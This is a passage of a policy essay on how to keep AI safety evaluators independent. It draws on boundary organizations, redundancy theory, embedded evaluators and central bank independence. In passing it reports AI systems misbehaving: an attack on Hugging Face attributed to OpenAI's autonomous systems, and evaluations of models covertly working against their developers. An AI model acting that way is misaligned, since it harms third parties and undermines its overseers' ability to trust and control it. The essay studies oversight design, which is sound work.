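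Another of Gieryn's cases resembles the dispute over the American institute. In 1982 the Reagan administration worried that the Soviet Union was using openly published American research to build weapons. That August, the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at a conference of optical engineers, although the work was unclassified. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences argued against such controls, saying that university research produced knowledge rather than instructions for building hardware, and that the serious leaks came from equipment sales and espionage. Yet the panel also hinted that Washington should spend more on university research because American technology depended on it. It relied on a sharp distinction between basic and applied science to defend researchers' freedom, but blurred that distinction to seek funding.

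The panel largely got its way. In 1985 Reagan signed a directive that left basic research open unless the government classified it. Under a similar rule in June 2026, officials would have had to justify keeping each report secret, and could not simply have told CAISI to pause.

Gieryn adds that scientists also use boundary-work to avoid blame, by blaming the consequences of their work on "scapegoats from outside". Safety institutes do this too. When the British government said that AISI would not be responsible for release decisions, it protected the testers from blame for a bad release as well as ministers' authority. That seems fair, since the testers have no power to stop a release. It was less fair of AISI to describe the misbehaviour of July 2026 as just what its tests exist to uncover, because that made its own mistakes look like a normal part of the science.

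So people argue for where the border between measuring and deciding should lie, and they can move it. Sheila Jasanoff, who studied how American regulators use scientific advisers, found that a blurred border can lead to better policy than a strict separation. But Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, warns that too much flexibility "may threaten some important values and interests", though nobody knows how much is too much.

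### An agent with two principals

David Guston, a political scientist, offered the boundary organization as a way to steady the border. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, give his three criteria:

- **Shared products.** The organization helps to create things that scientists and politicians can each use for their own purposes. A patent is an example, because it lets a scientist prove who made a discovery and lets a politician count what public research has produced.
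- **Shared participation.** People from both sides take part, along with professionals who often mediate between them.
- **Separate accountability.** The organization has "distinct lines of accountability" to science and to politics.

The workshop's clearest example of separate accountability is the county educator, who brings university research to farmers on the American High Plains. A state university employs the educator, so scientists can object if the educator relies on bad science or tells farmers only what they want to hear. An elected county committee helps set the educator's priorities and can recommend hiring or firing, so it can act if the educator neglects the farmers.

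Guston uses principal-agent theory, which economists use to study delegation, to explain why this should work. A principal gives a task to an agent who knows things the principal does not and does things the principal cannot see, so the principal monitors the agent and rewards good work. A boundary organization has two principals and needs resources from both, so it would risk losing support if it served one at the other's expense. Guston thinks that being responsive to opposing authorities makes such a body stable. Advocates of legal insulation would instead make it stable by keeping outside authorities from interfering with it.

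Some simple algebra, which is not Guston's, shows how much a second principal can do. Let s be the slant in a report, with 0 for an honest one. Ministers want a slant of m, scientists want 0, and the numbers w and v measure how much hold each has over the institute. An institute that tries to disappoint both as little as possible minimises

w(s − m)² + vs²

and so chooses s = wm/(w + v). Suppose ministers want a slant of 4. If scientists have no hold (v = 0), the slant is 4. If the two have equal hold, it is 2. A scientific principal therefore reduces the slant without removing it. The slant disappears only if the principals pull equally hard in opposite directions, for example if one wants 4 and the other wants −4. If one of those two then gains three times the hold of the other, the slant returns to 2.

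The two best-known boundary organizations, the Health Effects Institute and the Office of Technology Assessment, both answered to principals with opposing demands, and neither simply balanced science against politics.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Guston's criteria describe how to build a boundary organization. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) describes what its advice must be like if anyone is to use it. The paper starts with an imaginary case in which one scientist advises one decision maker. The advice has to be salient, meaning relevant to a choice the decision maker faces. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the decision maker will listen to whoever seems more credible, meaning scientifically sound and trustworthy. If there is also a second decision maker with different interests, the advice must be legitimate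 too, meaning that both decision makers regard the process behind it as fair and open to their concerns.

Advice fails if it falls too low on any of the three, however well it does on the others. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, a later article (2003), also argues for raising all three at once. But trying to raise one often lowers another. Scientists who work closely with decision makers ask more useful questions, but outsiders may suspect that politics has tainted the answers. If scientists shut themselves away to protect their credibility, they lose touch with what decision makers need.

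Both founding institutes have made such trade-offs. The timing of the AISI directors' letter to Andy Burnham made it highly salient but somewhat less credible. When ministers dropped bias from AISI's remit, they may have made its work more salient to the security agencies, but they gave people who worry about discrimination less reason to think the process took account of them.

Cash and colleagues also observe that most people cannot judge technical advice for themselves, so they judge it by who took part, which organization was involved and how it did the work. An institute can therefore lose credibility by moving closer to a head of government even if its findings stay the same. Over time people can also check whether the scientists were right, but that helps little with a warning about a danger that may arise only once.

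Their evidence includes two comparisons. In south-west Nebraska, a local water district and a county extension agent brought farmers, state officials and federal scientists together to build a computer model of a shrinking aquifer. Farmers and officials chose the questions, such as what a cap on pumping would do, and scientists built the model and had their peers review it. Several Texas districts over the same aquifer had no such go-between. By the late 1990s they were ready to limit pumping but had no credible figures to persuade farmers. In the second comparison, a centre serving Hawaii, Guam and other Pacific islands made useful climate forecasts by combining large models with local rainfall data, while southern Africa had no equivalent body and made less use of forecasts. These comparisons support the theory, but the Texas districts also lacked close links to universities and state agencies,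 which might have helped them even without a go-between.

### The Health Effects Institute

In the late 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car makers did not trust each other's research. Congress made this distrust worse in 1977 by requiring car makers to prove that their products did not endanger public health, because the EPA had no reason to believe the car makers' proof. Charles Powers, an executive at the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, an EPA official, persuaded both sides to pay for a separate body, the Health Effects Institute (HEI). Each side contributed about $3 million.

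HEI's design gives its sponsors a say in the research questions but not in the findings. The sponsors approve the members of HEI's board, which then acts independently. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. HEI asks the sponsors what they need to know, and then a research committee of experts develops the projects and helps select the scientists. A different committee reviews the finished work, and HEI publishes that committee's critique alongside the scientists' report.

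When the National Academy of Sciences reviewed HEI in 1993, it found the research good but not relevant or timely enough. In Cash and colleagues' terms, HEI was credible but not salient enough. HEI responded by broadening its board, sponsors and research topics, and by starting to reanalyse other researchers' data.

It became known for reanalyzing two studies of fine particles in the air. The Harvard Six Cities study had found death rates 26% higher in its most polluted city than in its least polluted. A larger study, using American Cancer Society data on about half a million people, had found a difference of 17%. The EPA relied on both when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the Harvard researchers refused to publish it because they had promised the participants confidentiality.

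Harvard asked HEI to arrange an independent check. HEI chose a team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which got access to the confidential data. The team audited the records, repeated the original calculations and then analysed the data in many other ways. Its report, which HEI published in 2000, put the two differences at 28% and 18%, almost the same as before. The team also found, in the critics' favour, that sulphur dioxide was linked to deaths too, which made it harder to blame fine particles alone, and that the risk was greater among people with less education.

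The reanalysis is the best evidence for the boundary model. HEI drew half its core money from industry, so companies could hardly call it an arm of the EPA when it confirmed findings that many of them had attacked. The outcome also fits the algebra, since the sponsors had opposite interests and paid equally. But it is one case, and HEI had the advantage that the original studies were sound, so an honest reanalysis vindicated the regulator. Nobody knows how the EPA would have treated HEI if Krewski's team had found a serious error.

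The reanalysis did not end the political dispute. In 2013 the House Science Committee subpoenaed the EPA for data behind the same studies. In January 2021 the EPA, under President Trump, issued a rule that would have given less weight to studies whose data were not public, and a court threw it out within weeks. According to *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026), the agency decided in January 2026 to stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets air pollution limits, so a finding about deaths can remain credible and still count for less in those decisions.

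The EPA, HEI's public sponsor, may also have less to give. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, the Democratic congressman Tonko (2026) criticized the administration's 2027 budget request, which would cut the EPA's funding by more than 52%. If the EPA paid less and industry paid the same, industry would gain influence over HEI. HEI was still operating in autumn 2026. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI's Summer Fellowship Program* (2022), a web page updated that September, said applications for summer 2027 would open in November.

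An AI safety institute could copy HEI's practice of publishing critiques more easily than the way it is funded. Institutes already depend on companies for access to unreleased models, and taking company money would add to that dependence. An independent panel could examine each major evaluation and publish its comments. The obstacle is speed, since Krewski's team took years and AISI published its report on Mythos six days after the model's announcement. The panel would probably have to comment after publication, when its criticism could still affect the next test but not the first headlines.

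### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise its committees on technical questions. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. OTA's reports usually gave legislators policy options and left the choice to them, so both parties could use the same report.

Expert staffs who work for presidents often become partisan. In his 1996 book *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did not because it had many masters. A president is a single client who can reward loyalty. Power in Congress is divided between parties and among committees, so a report written to please one chairman could offend others whose support OTA also needed. On this account, OTA's staff stayed neutral so that the agency could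 survive in Congress, and they did not have to be unusually virtuous to do so.

The strategy worked until 1995, when Republicans, who had won both houses of Congress the previous November, ended OTA's funding. They had promised to cut spending, starting with Congress itself. Guston and colleagues attribute the closure mainly to "the agenda of fiscal discipline", although some Republicans also resented OTA's reports on missile defence in the 1980s.

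While OTA existed, its neutrality earned it trust and some supporters in both parties. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, led an attempt in the House to save it. But neutrality gave no group of legislators a strong reason to fight for OTA, which was useful to many of them but essential to very few. A partisan OTA would have had a protector in one party, though it would probably have lost its credibility with the other much sooner.

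The Congressional Budget Office shows that a neutral adviser to Congress can survive. It went through the same change of majority as OTA, but Congress needs its cost estimates to write budgets and pass bills. By law, no decision had to wait for an OTA report, and none has to wait for a finding from AISI or the American institute.

OTA also had a statute, the Technology Assessment Act. Congress never repealed it, but the office has no money or staff. An institute can lose its funding in a single budget whether it relies on Guston's two principals or on a legal guarantee.

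### How the two institutes score

AISI and its American counterpart resemble boundary organizations in what they do. Araujo and colleagues describe cooperation as one of the core functions of the first institutes, which connect government, industry and society. Guston's criteria, however, depend more on who can hold an institute accountable than on whether it connects these groups.

| Guston's criterion | AISI | American institute |
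|---|---|---|
| Shared products | Mostly met. Ministers cite its test scores, and researchers use its free testing software, Inspect | Partly met. It publishes guidance and reports on Chinese models, but officials paused its public reports in June 2026 |
| Shared participation | Partly met. Scientists work inside the civil service, but outside scientists do not share control of the agenda | Partly met. It convened a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups in 2024, but officials control its agenda |
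| Accountability to politics | Met. It answers to Cabinet Office ministers and gives evidence to committees of MPs | Met. It answers to the commerce secretary through NIST, informally to the White House, and to Congress |
| Accountability to science | Not met. No scientific body can require it to explain or correct a finding | Barely met. NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology reviews the agency as a whole |

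Rost uses a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, which helps explain the last two rows. The test requires that somebody can see what a body does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences if the justification is poor. On the political side, ministers can do all of this to either institute, and legislative committees can do some of it.

Other scientists can dispute what AISI publishes, but they cannot make it reply. Journal referees can reject a paper, and they see only what AISI chooses to submit. In 2023 AISI inherited an external advisory board from the taskforce that preceded it, which can advise but not demand a correction. The review that AISI planned with METR after the July incident comes closest to scientific accountability, but AISI proposed it and meant it to cover a single episode.

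The American institute has slightly more outside review on paper. By law, outside experts on the Visiting Committee review the work of its parent agency, NIST, and report on it to Congress through the commerce secretary. But NIST has several thousand employees and the committee looks at whole programmes, so it gives any particular evaluation little scrutiny. It also has no power over the White House officials who have drawn the institute closer to them.

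In the algebra, v is close to zero for both institutes. Both also lack the opposing principals that kept OTA and HEI honest. The companies can't be relied on to fill that role, because a company and a minister often want the same slant, for instance when the minister has promised to buy the company's model.

Supporters of the boundary model would therefore have to create a scientific body for the institute to answer to. This could be a review board that sees confidential methods and has the right to publish its criticism. The Royal Society in Britain and the National Academies in the United States are obvious candidates to nominate some of its members. The board would need some power over the institute, such as a say in reappointing the director of research, or the institute could ignore it.

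### Objections and replies

Anyone who builds a theory from organizations that lasted can mistake luck for good design. Guston and colleagues described their workshop as a "plausibility probe" that looked for organizations fitting the criteria, and did not claim to have tested whether such organizations do better than others. Failed organizations also leave fewer records. Cvitanovic, Löf and colleagues (2018) write in *Building university-based boundary organisations that facilitate impacts on environmental policy and practice* that researchers seldom evaluate boundary organizations and rarely make the results public when they do.

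The comparisons with Texas and southern Africa are a partial answer, because they include places without a boundary organization. *On Being All Things to All People* (Parker, 2014) also reports that formal arrangements between scientists and policy-makers increase the use of knowledge and make decision makers more confident in it. For safety institutes, though, greater use and confidence are not enough, because a minister who wants political cover will also use a finding eagerly and express full confidence in it.

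Guston's definition of success has the same problem. He counts a boundary organization as successful if it pleases both principals and remains stable. An institute might meet that definition for years by avoiding every awkward subject. HEI's reanalysis is impressive because it addressed a question with a right answer that could have displeased somebody, and a fair test of an AI safety institute would be whether it produces findings of that kind.

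A more serious objection is that both sides may not want to keep the border. Cash and colleagues argue that they do, because scientists need it to protect their credibility and politicians need it to protect their claim to be the ones who represent the public. This was a reasonable view of American environmental policy. Pohl (2008), in *From science to policy through transdisciplinary research*, summarises Jasanoff's finding that the EPA re-established the border between science and policy after the two had mixed for a time. Jasanoff thought such borders indispensable because uncertainty could otherwise paralyse decisions.

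But a regulator like the EPA has to defend its rules in court against companies that will attack any sign that politics shaped the science. Officials who decide on AI models with little prospect of a lawsuit have less need for a clear border between the two. The administration could restrict Mythos and Fable without CAISI's tests because nobody was going to ask for them. But a minister who wants political cover wants the border to look intact, since a finding gives cover only if the public thinks scientists reached it freely. That minister will praise the institute's independence in public and pressure its director in private. The theory is therefore weakest when an institute most needs protection.

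Guston would reply that some political intrusion should not worry anyone, because science intrudes on politics in return and an organization "tethered to both" does not slide too far. But the two present institutes are tethered strongly to politics and hardly at all to science, so political intrusion should worry people more than it did Guston.

Answering to both science and politics is also hard on the people in the middle. John Parker and Beatrice Crona described this in a 2012 study of a centre at Arizona State University that advises on water supply in the desert around Phoenix. University leaders, academic colleagues, funders and water managers made different and sometimes incompatible demands of the centre. Its staff had to keep renegotiating and never reached the settled balance that Guston's theory suggests. Practitioners at a workshop that Pew (2016) reported on also described overlapping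 tensions over power, credibility, legitimacy and timing.

Safety institutes probably have a harder time than the water centre. A scientist at AISI may want to publish to keep a reputation among colleagues, while security officials want the findings kept quiet, a company wants its secrets protected and a minister wants an answer quickly. The scientist could usually earn more by joining one of the companies. Requiring an institute to answer to a scientific body as well, without adding staff, would increase these pressures.

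Replies to this objection are mostly practical. Parker concludes that active facilitation is the key to bridging the interests of different groups, so someone must have that job. In *Toward a general theory of boundary work*, Clark, Tomich and colleagues (2010) argue that different kinds of boundary work need different kinds of support. An institute could, for example, have some staff brief ministers and others defend its test methods to outside scientists. Until September 2026, Jade Leung combined AISI's technical work with advising the prime minister.

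## The case for several evaluators

Proponents of several evaluators think that no single institute can be made safe from political pressure, because someone will always be able to cut its budget, replace its director or cut off its access to the models it tests. They want several bodies to examine the same models and be able to contradict one another. The public could then believe a finding without trusting any one tester.

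### Landau's airliner

The political scientist Martin Landau gave the classic argument for redundancy in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He begins with a flight on which the crew took the passengers through emergency routines. The pilot later told him that there had been a problem with the rudder, but other features of the aircraft had let him compensate. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system".

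Landau argued that overlap between agencies, which public administrators tended to treat as waste, can make a system more reliable. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military purchasing, quotes his argument. He relied on a proof by the mathematician John von Neumann that unreliable parts can form a system more reliable than any of them, and that adding a few parts improves reliability a great deal. Overlap also exposes mistakes. Landau wrote that in an organisation with the bare minimum of parts, "error could not be detected" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

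Araujo and colleagues report that some analysts criticised the first AI safety institutes for overlapping with existing standards bodies. By Landau's reasoning, a standards body that repeats an institute's test is useful as long as it can publish a different result.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose three evaluators each find a dangerous flaw in a model, and each has a 30% chance of staying silent for reasons unrelated to the others, such as a timid director. The chance that all three stay silent is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

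Suppose there is a 20% chance that some event silences every evaluator at once, and that each evaluator otherwise has an independent 30% chance of staying silent. With three evaluators, the chance that nobody speaks is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3³, or about 22%. With one, it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%. These probabilities are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| Evaluators | No shared cause | 10% chance of a shared cause | 20% chance of a shared cause |
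|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% | 44% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 12% | 22% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 11% | 21% |

Three evaluators are much better than one, but a fourth hardly helps. Halving the chance that a single cause compromises all three helps far more than adding a fourth. Having evaluators that depend on different people therefore matters more than having many of them.

Having several evaluators protects against suppressed findings more easily than against distorted ones. If each of three evaluators independently slants its report with probability 0.3, always in the same direction, the reports will disagree 63% of the time. Proponents are right that a distorted finding would often stand out, but readers need to see the test methods to know which finding is distorted. A reader who simply believes the majority will still be misled about 22% of the time.

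Aircraft can also fail from a shared cause. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 burst over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three of its hydraulic systems. Several events could do the same to AI evaluators:

- **Companies withdraw access.** One decision by Anthropic or OpenAI can shut every outside tester out of its unreleased models.
- **A government imposes secrecy.** When Washington restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to citizens in June 2026, the rule on its face excluded foreign testers, whatever Anthropic wanted.
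- **A dominant funder leaves.** Evaluators that live on grants from one foundation can all lose their staff in the same year.

Evaluators can also all miss the same problem when no one is pressuring them. In summer 2026, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, suffered an attack that NPR attributes to OpenAI's autonomous systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final version of a model could not have caught it, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If so, several evaluators who all tested the final version would have missed it too.

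In 2026, redundancy worked at first and then partly failed. While CAISI's reports were on hold, outsiders could still read about flaws that AISI had found in American models. But in September the White House held up AISI's access to new models, so the government that had paused CAISI's reports could also delay AISI's tests.

### When more evaluators make things worse

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models agencies that choose how hard to work and may not share the aims of the politician who employs them. In the model, having several agencies helps most when none of them shares the politician's aims. Several agencies can also do worse than one, because each may leave the work to the others.

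This model is relevant to the dispute with advocates of legal insulation if the public takes the politician's place. Extra evaluators would be less valuable if the public could trust one institute, but the case for having several is stronger as long as neither founding institute has legal protection.

Each extra evaluator is another place from which a dangerous model can leak. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* makes a similar point about nuclear plants, where hiring more guards may increase the chance of hiring one who helps terrorists. If each evaluator had a 5% chance a year of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of three would do so is about 14%. AISI's incident in July 2026 shows that a test can endanger outsiders. These risks are a good reason to limit how many bodies receive models with the safeguards off, but they don't justify having only one.

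Ministers can also exploit disagreement between evaluators. With three reports, a minister can quote the most convenient one, or say that the experts disagree and do nothing. A single institute gives ministers less choice, but its report may be wrong.

### Foreign institutes and the International AI Safety Report

Other governments' institutes are the most obvious source of a second opinion. Ten institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the AI Security Institute. They come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from the name, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025)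 noted. Britain became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The network mainly works on the science of testing. Common methods make results easier to compare, but they also spread the same mistakes. Two institutes also don't always provide independent assessments. When AISI and CAISI assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together, they used AISI's simulated network and published one set of scores, so readers couldn't compare the institutes' results. Separate reports would have cost more but given readers more information.

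The International AI Safety Report provides a different kind of check by reviewing published research. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts from many countries contribute. It can contradict a minister's false claims about the science, but it cannot replace a suppressed evaluation because it involves no testing of models. AISI also houses the report's secretariat, which gives British ministers some power over it.

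### Evaluators outside government

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already given METR, the American nonprofit that AISI chose to review its July incident, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR used this access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' intentions.

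In November, METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own development. The report alarmed people in the field and added to calls for regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). More than three weeks later, AISI's directors warned Andy Burnham about the same trend in a letter. Readers who suspect that Burnham's office influenced the letter can compare it with the report from METR, which had no evident reason to please him. The agreement between the two only moderately supports the warning, because both groups may have drawn on the same evidence.

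Since autumn 2026, evaluators have also begun to work inside the companies. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which will publish its results. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

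| Evaluator | Subject at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

The four evaluators have mostly divided the work among themselves, which covers more ground but leaves little redundancy. If Transluce misses something in its review, no other evaluator is likely to repeat that review and find it. To get what Landau wanted, OpenAI would have to let at least two evaluators examine the same question and publish separately.

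The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new body between government and the private sector. It would be a federally funded research and development centre, which an outside organisation runs under a long-term agreement with an agency. The best-known example is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages. The laboratory would not be bound by federal pay limits, which matters because new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap for most government staff. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up.

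The proposal is a better plan for hiring experts than for getting a second opinion. The Commerce Department would sponsor the laboratory and CAISI would help to oversee it, so the same officials could probably silence both. The laboratory's mission would also include promoting American AI exports. But its scientists would not be federal employees, so the commerce secretary could not directly dismiss them. The proposal also cites an expert panel's view that the best sponsors set the research objectives and let the laboratories decide how to meet them. A different sponsor, such as the National Science Foundation, would make the laboratory a much better check on CAISI.

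### Whether escaping ministers means depending on companies

Evaluators outside government need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, just as the institutes do. OpenAI's terms are narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. When approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo's team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

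Confidentiality terms limit what evaluators can publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Anthropic can likewise require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

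These terms are restrictive, but they are written down and partly public. Apollo now has a firmer stated right to publish bad news about OpenAI than AISI or CAISI has to publish any bad news.

Staff move between AI companies and evaluators, and from one evaluator to another. Paul Christiano left OpenAI and founded the research centre whose evaluation team became METR, before joining the American government's institute. Careers like his give testers knowledge they could hardly get elsewhere, and nothing suggests that he has favoured anyone. A subtler problem than favouritism is that people with the same background tend to worry about the same risks, so their separate reports may agree because of that shared background. OpenAI's rules for its evaluators include cooling-off periods, which can slow movement into the company but don't make evaluators' views more varied.

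Commercial ties can be harder to judge. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz says Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. Anthropic's evaluators include Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for survival, but it has a reason to want the partnership to go well.

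Philanthropic grants let evaluators avoid taking money from the companies, but make them dependent on a few funders. Coefficient Giving, a large American grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave Apollo some of its early funding. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which has published much of the best reporting on CAISI. If one foundation changed its priorities, some evaluators and some of the journalists who follow their work could lose income at the same time.

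An evaluator outside ministers' control depends on companies, at least for access to unreleased models, and companies often want the same reassuring results as ministers do.

### Access rights, levies and published terms

The most direct remedy is a legal right of access to models. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models on the European market and appoint independent experts to evaluate them. A company could not end such an evaluation because it disliked the results. But it could keep the model out of Europe, and the Commission's power does little about models used only inside a company, where Apollo thinks some of the worst risks may arise.

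The draft Great American AI Act would require large developers to have licensed private auditors, who would also gain access through the law. But if developers can choose their auditors, the auditors have a reason to please them.

A pooled levy would stop developers from punishing critical evaluators by cutting off their income. Each large developer would pay according to its size, and a board would distribute the fund in grants lasting several years. The Health Effects Institute, which government and industry fund jointly, is a partial precedent. But the board would become a new way for all the evaluators to be silenced at once. Suppose there are three evaluators, and the levy cuts each one's own chance of silence from 30% to 10% but raises the chance that a shared cause silences them all from 20% to 25%. The chance that all three stay silent would rise from 22% to 25%. At least one evaluator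 should therefore have another source of funding.

Disclosing the terms of an evaluation is the easiest safeguard to adopt, and some evaluators already do it. METR said in its report on the four companies that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Apollo won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers who know the terms can tell whether an evaluator found nothing or could not look or publish.

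More than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, want to make such practices standard. Their open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), says companies should embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree. It would bar payment that depends on findings and allow only time-limited redactions for reasons such as security and privacy. It also calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Some signatories work for evaluators that would benefit, but that does not make the conditions less sensible.

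All five conditions concern interference by companies. The letter includes no request for protection from governments, although an export control or a secrecy order could stop an embedded evaluator as easily as it could stop CAISI.

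## Does legal insulation hold against a determined government?

A government can use an export control or a secrecy order to stop any evaluator, public or private, unless a law forbids it and the government obeys that law. Central banks offer the best evidence on how often governments obey such laws. Economists have scored the laws that protect these banks, counted the governors who left office, and compared both with inflation in dozens of countries.

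### Scoring laws and counting governors

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, read the central bank laws of up to 72 countries for the years 1950 to 1989. They scored each law on 16 points, from 0 for least independent to 1 for most, and combined the scores into an index:

| Part of the law | Weight | Scores 1 | Scores 0 |
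|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's term, appointment and dismissal | 20% | Term of over eight years | The executive can dismiss the governor unconditionally |
| Who sets policy and wins disputes | 15% | The bank has the last word on its own objectives | The executive always prevails |
| The bank's objective | 15% | Stable prices come first | The law does not mention stable prices |
| Limits on lending to the government | 50% | The law forbids direct loans | No limit |

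West Germany's central bank law in the 1980s scored 0.69 for independence, America's 0.48, Turkey's 0.46 and Poland's 0.10. These scores cover only the text of the laws, not how governments applied them. Turkey's central bank was almost as independent on paper as the Federal Reserve, yet prices rose at least eight times as fast there as in the United States.

Their second measure is how often the central bank governor changed, whatever the law said. A rate of 0.2 changes a year means governors last five years on average. Above about 0.25, governors change more often than most governments do, so politicians can keep choosing new ones and no governor can plan past the next election. From 1950 to 1989 the American rate was 0.13, the Turkish rate 0.40 and the Argentine rate 0.93. Argentine law gave governors four years, but by custom they offered to resign whenever the government, or even just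 the finance minister, changed.

Legal protection and turnover of central bank governors relate to inflation differently in rich and poor countries. In industrial countries, stronger laws went with lower inflation. Money lost about 3 percentage points less of its value each year under a law like West Germany's than under one like Norway's. Turnover had no clear effect there, partly because no industrial country changed governors more than once every five years on average. In developing countries, the law made no visible difference, but higher turnover went with higher inflation. A gap in turnover as large as the one between the United States and Turkey went with money losing about 7.5 percentage points more of its value each year.

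Cukierman and colleagues suspect that industrial countries have a stronger habit of obeying the law. Causation also runs both ways between inflation and the turnover of central bank governors. In their data, frequent changes of governor in one period predicted inflation in the next, and vice versa.

In industrial countries, the limits on central bank lending to the government accounted for the effect of the law, and the rules on the governor's term, appointment and dismissal added nothing significant. That should worry advocates of legal insulation, although the parts of a law tend to go together, so their effects are hard to separate. Still, a ban on lending is easier to police than a rule about good reasons for dismissal. The nearest equivalent for an AI safety institute would be a duty to publish by a set date.

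The director under House bill H.R. 9363 would score zero on the 1992 scale for term, appointment and dismissal. The American institute changed heads twice between April and July 2026, counting Collin Burns, while Argentina's central bank averaged about one change a year.

### Whether the law causes the low inflation

The best-known study of central bank independence, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers's *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, and independence had no visible effect on growth or unemployment. Many governments concluded that changing the law could lower inflation without hurting growth or employment, and they rewrote their central bank laws in the 1990s.

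Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that laws making central banks independent may result from the same political pressure that keeps inflation low. Banks and other lenders lose when inflation erodes the value of what borrowers owe them. Where lenders are politically strong, they may obtain both low inflation and an independent central bank, and go on defending the bank afterwards. Posen built an index of how strongly a country's financial sector opposed inflation and how easily it could influence politics. Once he accounted for this, legal independence no longer predicted inflation.

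Later studies offer more support for legal insulation. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) found that gains in independence reduce inflation much more in the long run than in the short run, and that the long-run effect is larger in developing countries, the reverse of the 1992 pattern. The European Central Bank, which has an interest in the answer, reviewed 155 central banks over 50 years and also reported that independent banks control inflation better, according to the Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026). Neither result rules out Posen's objection, because a public that has turned against inflation may both demand a better law and elect governments that respect it.

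If Posen is even partly right, an AI safety institute needs both a statute and a powerful group that loses money when the institute's findings are false. Hospitals, insurers and banks that use AI might be such a group, but they are scattered and have other concerns. Developers have the most at stake in any one report, and they would often prefer a mild one.

### How often politicians push

Inflation data do not show what politicians did to influence central banks, so Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, searched regular country reports by two business information firms for accounts of governments pressuring 118 central banks between 2010 and 2018. She also recorded whether each bank reportedly resisted or gave in. About 10% of the banks faced pressure in an average year, nearly always for looser monetary policy.

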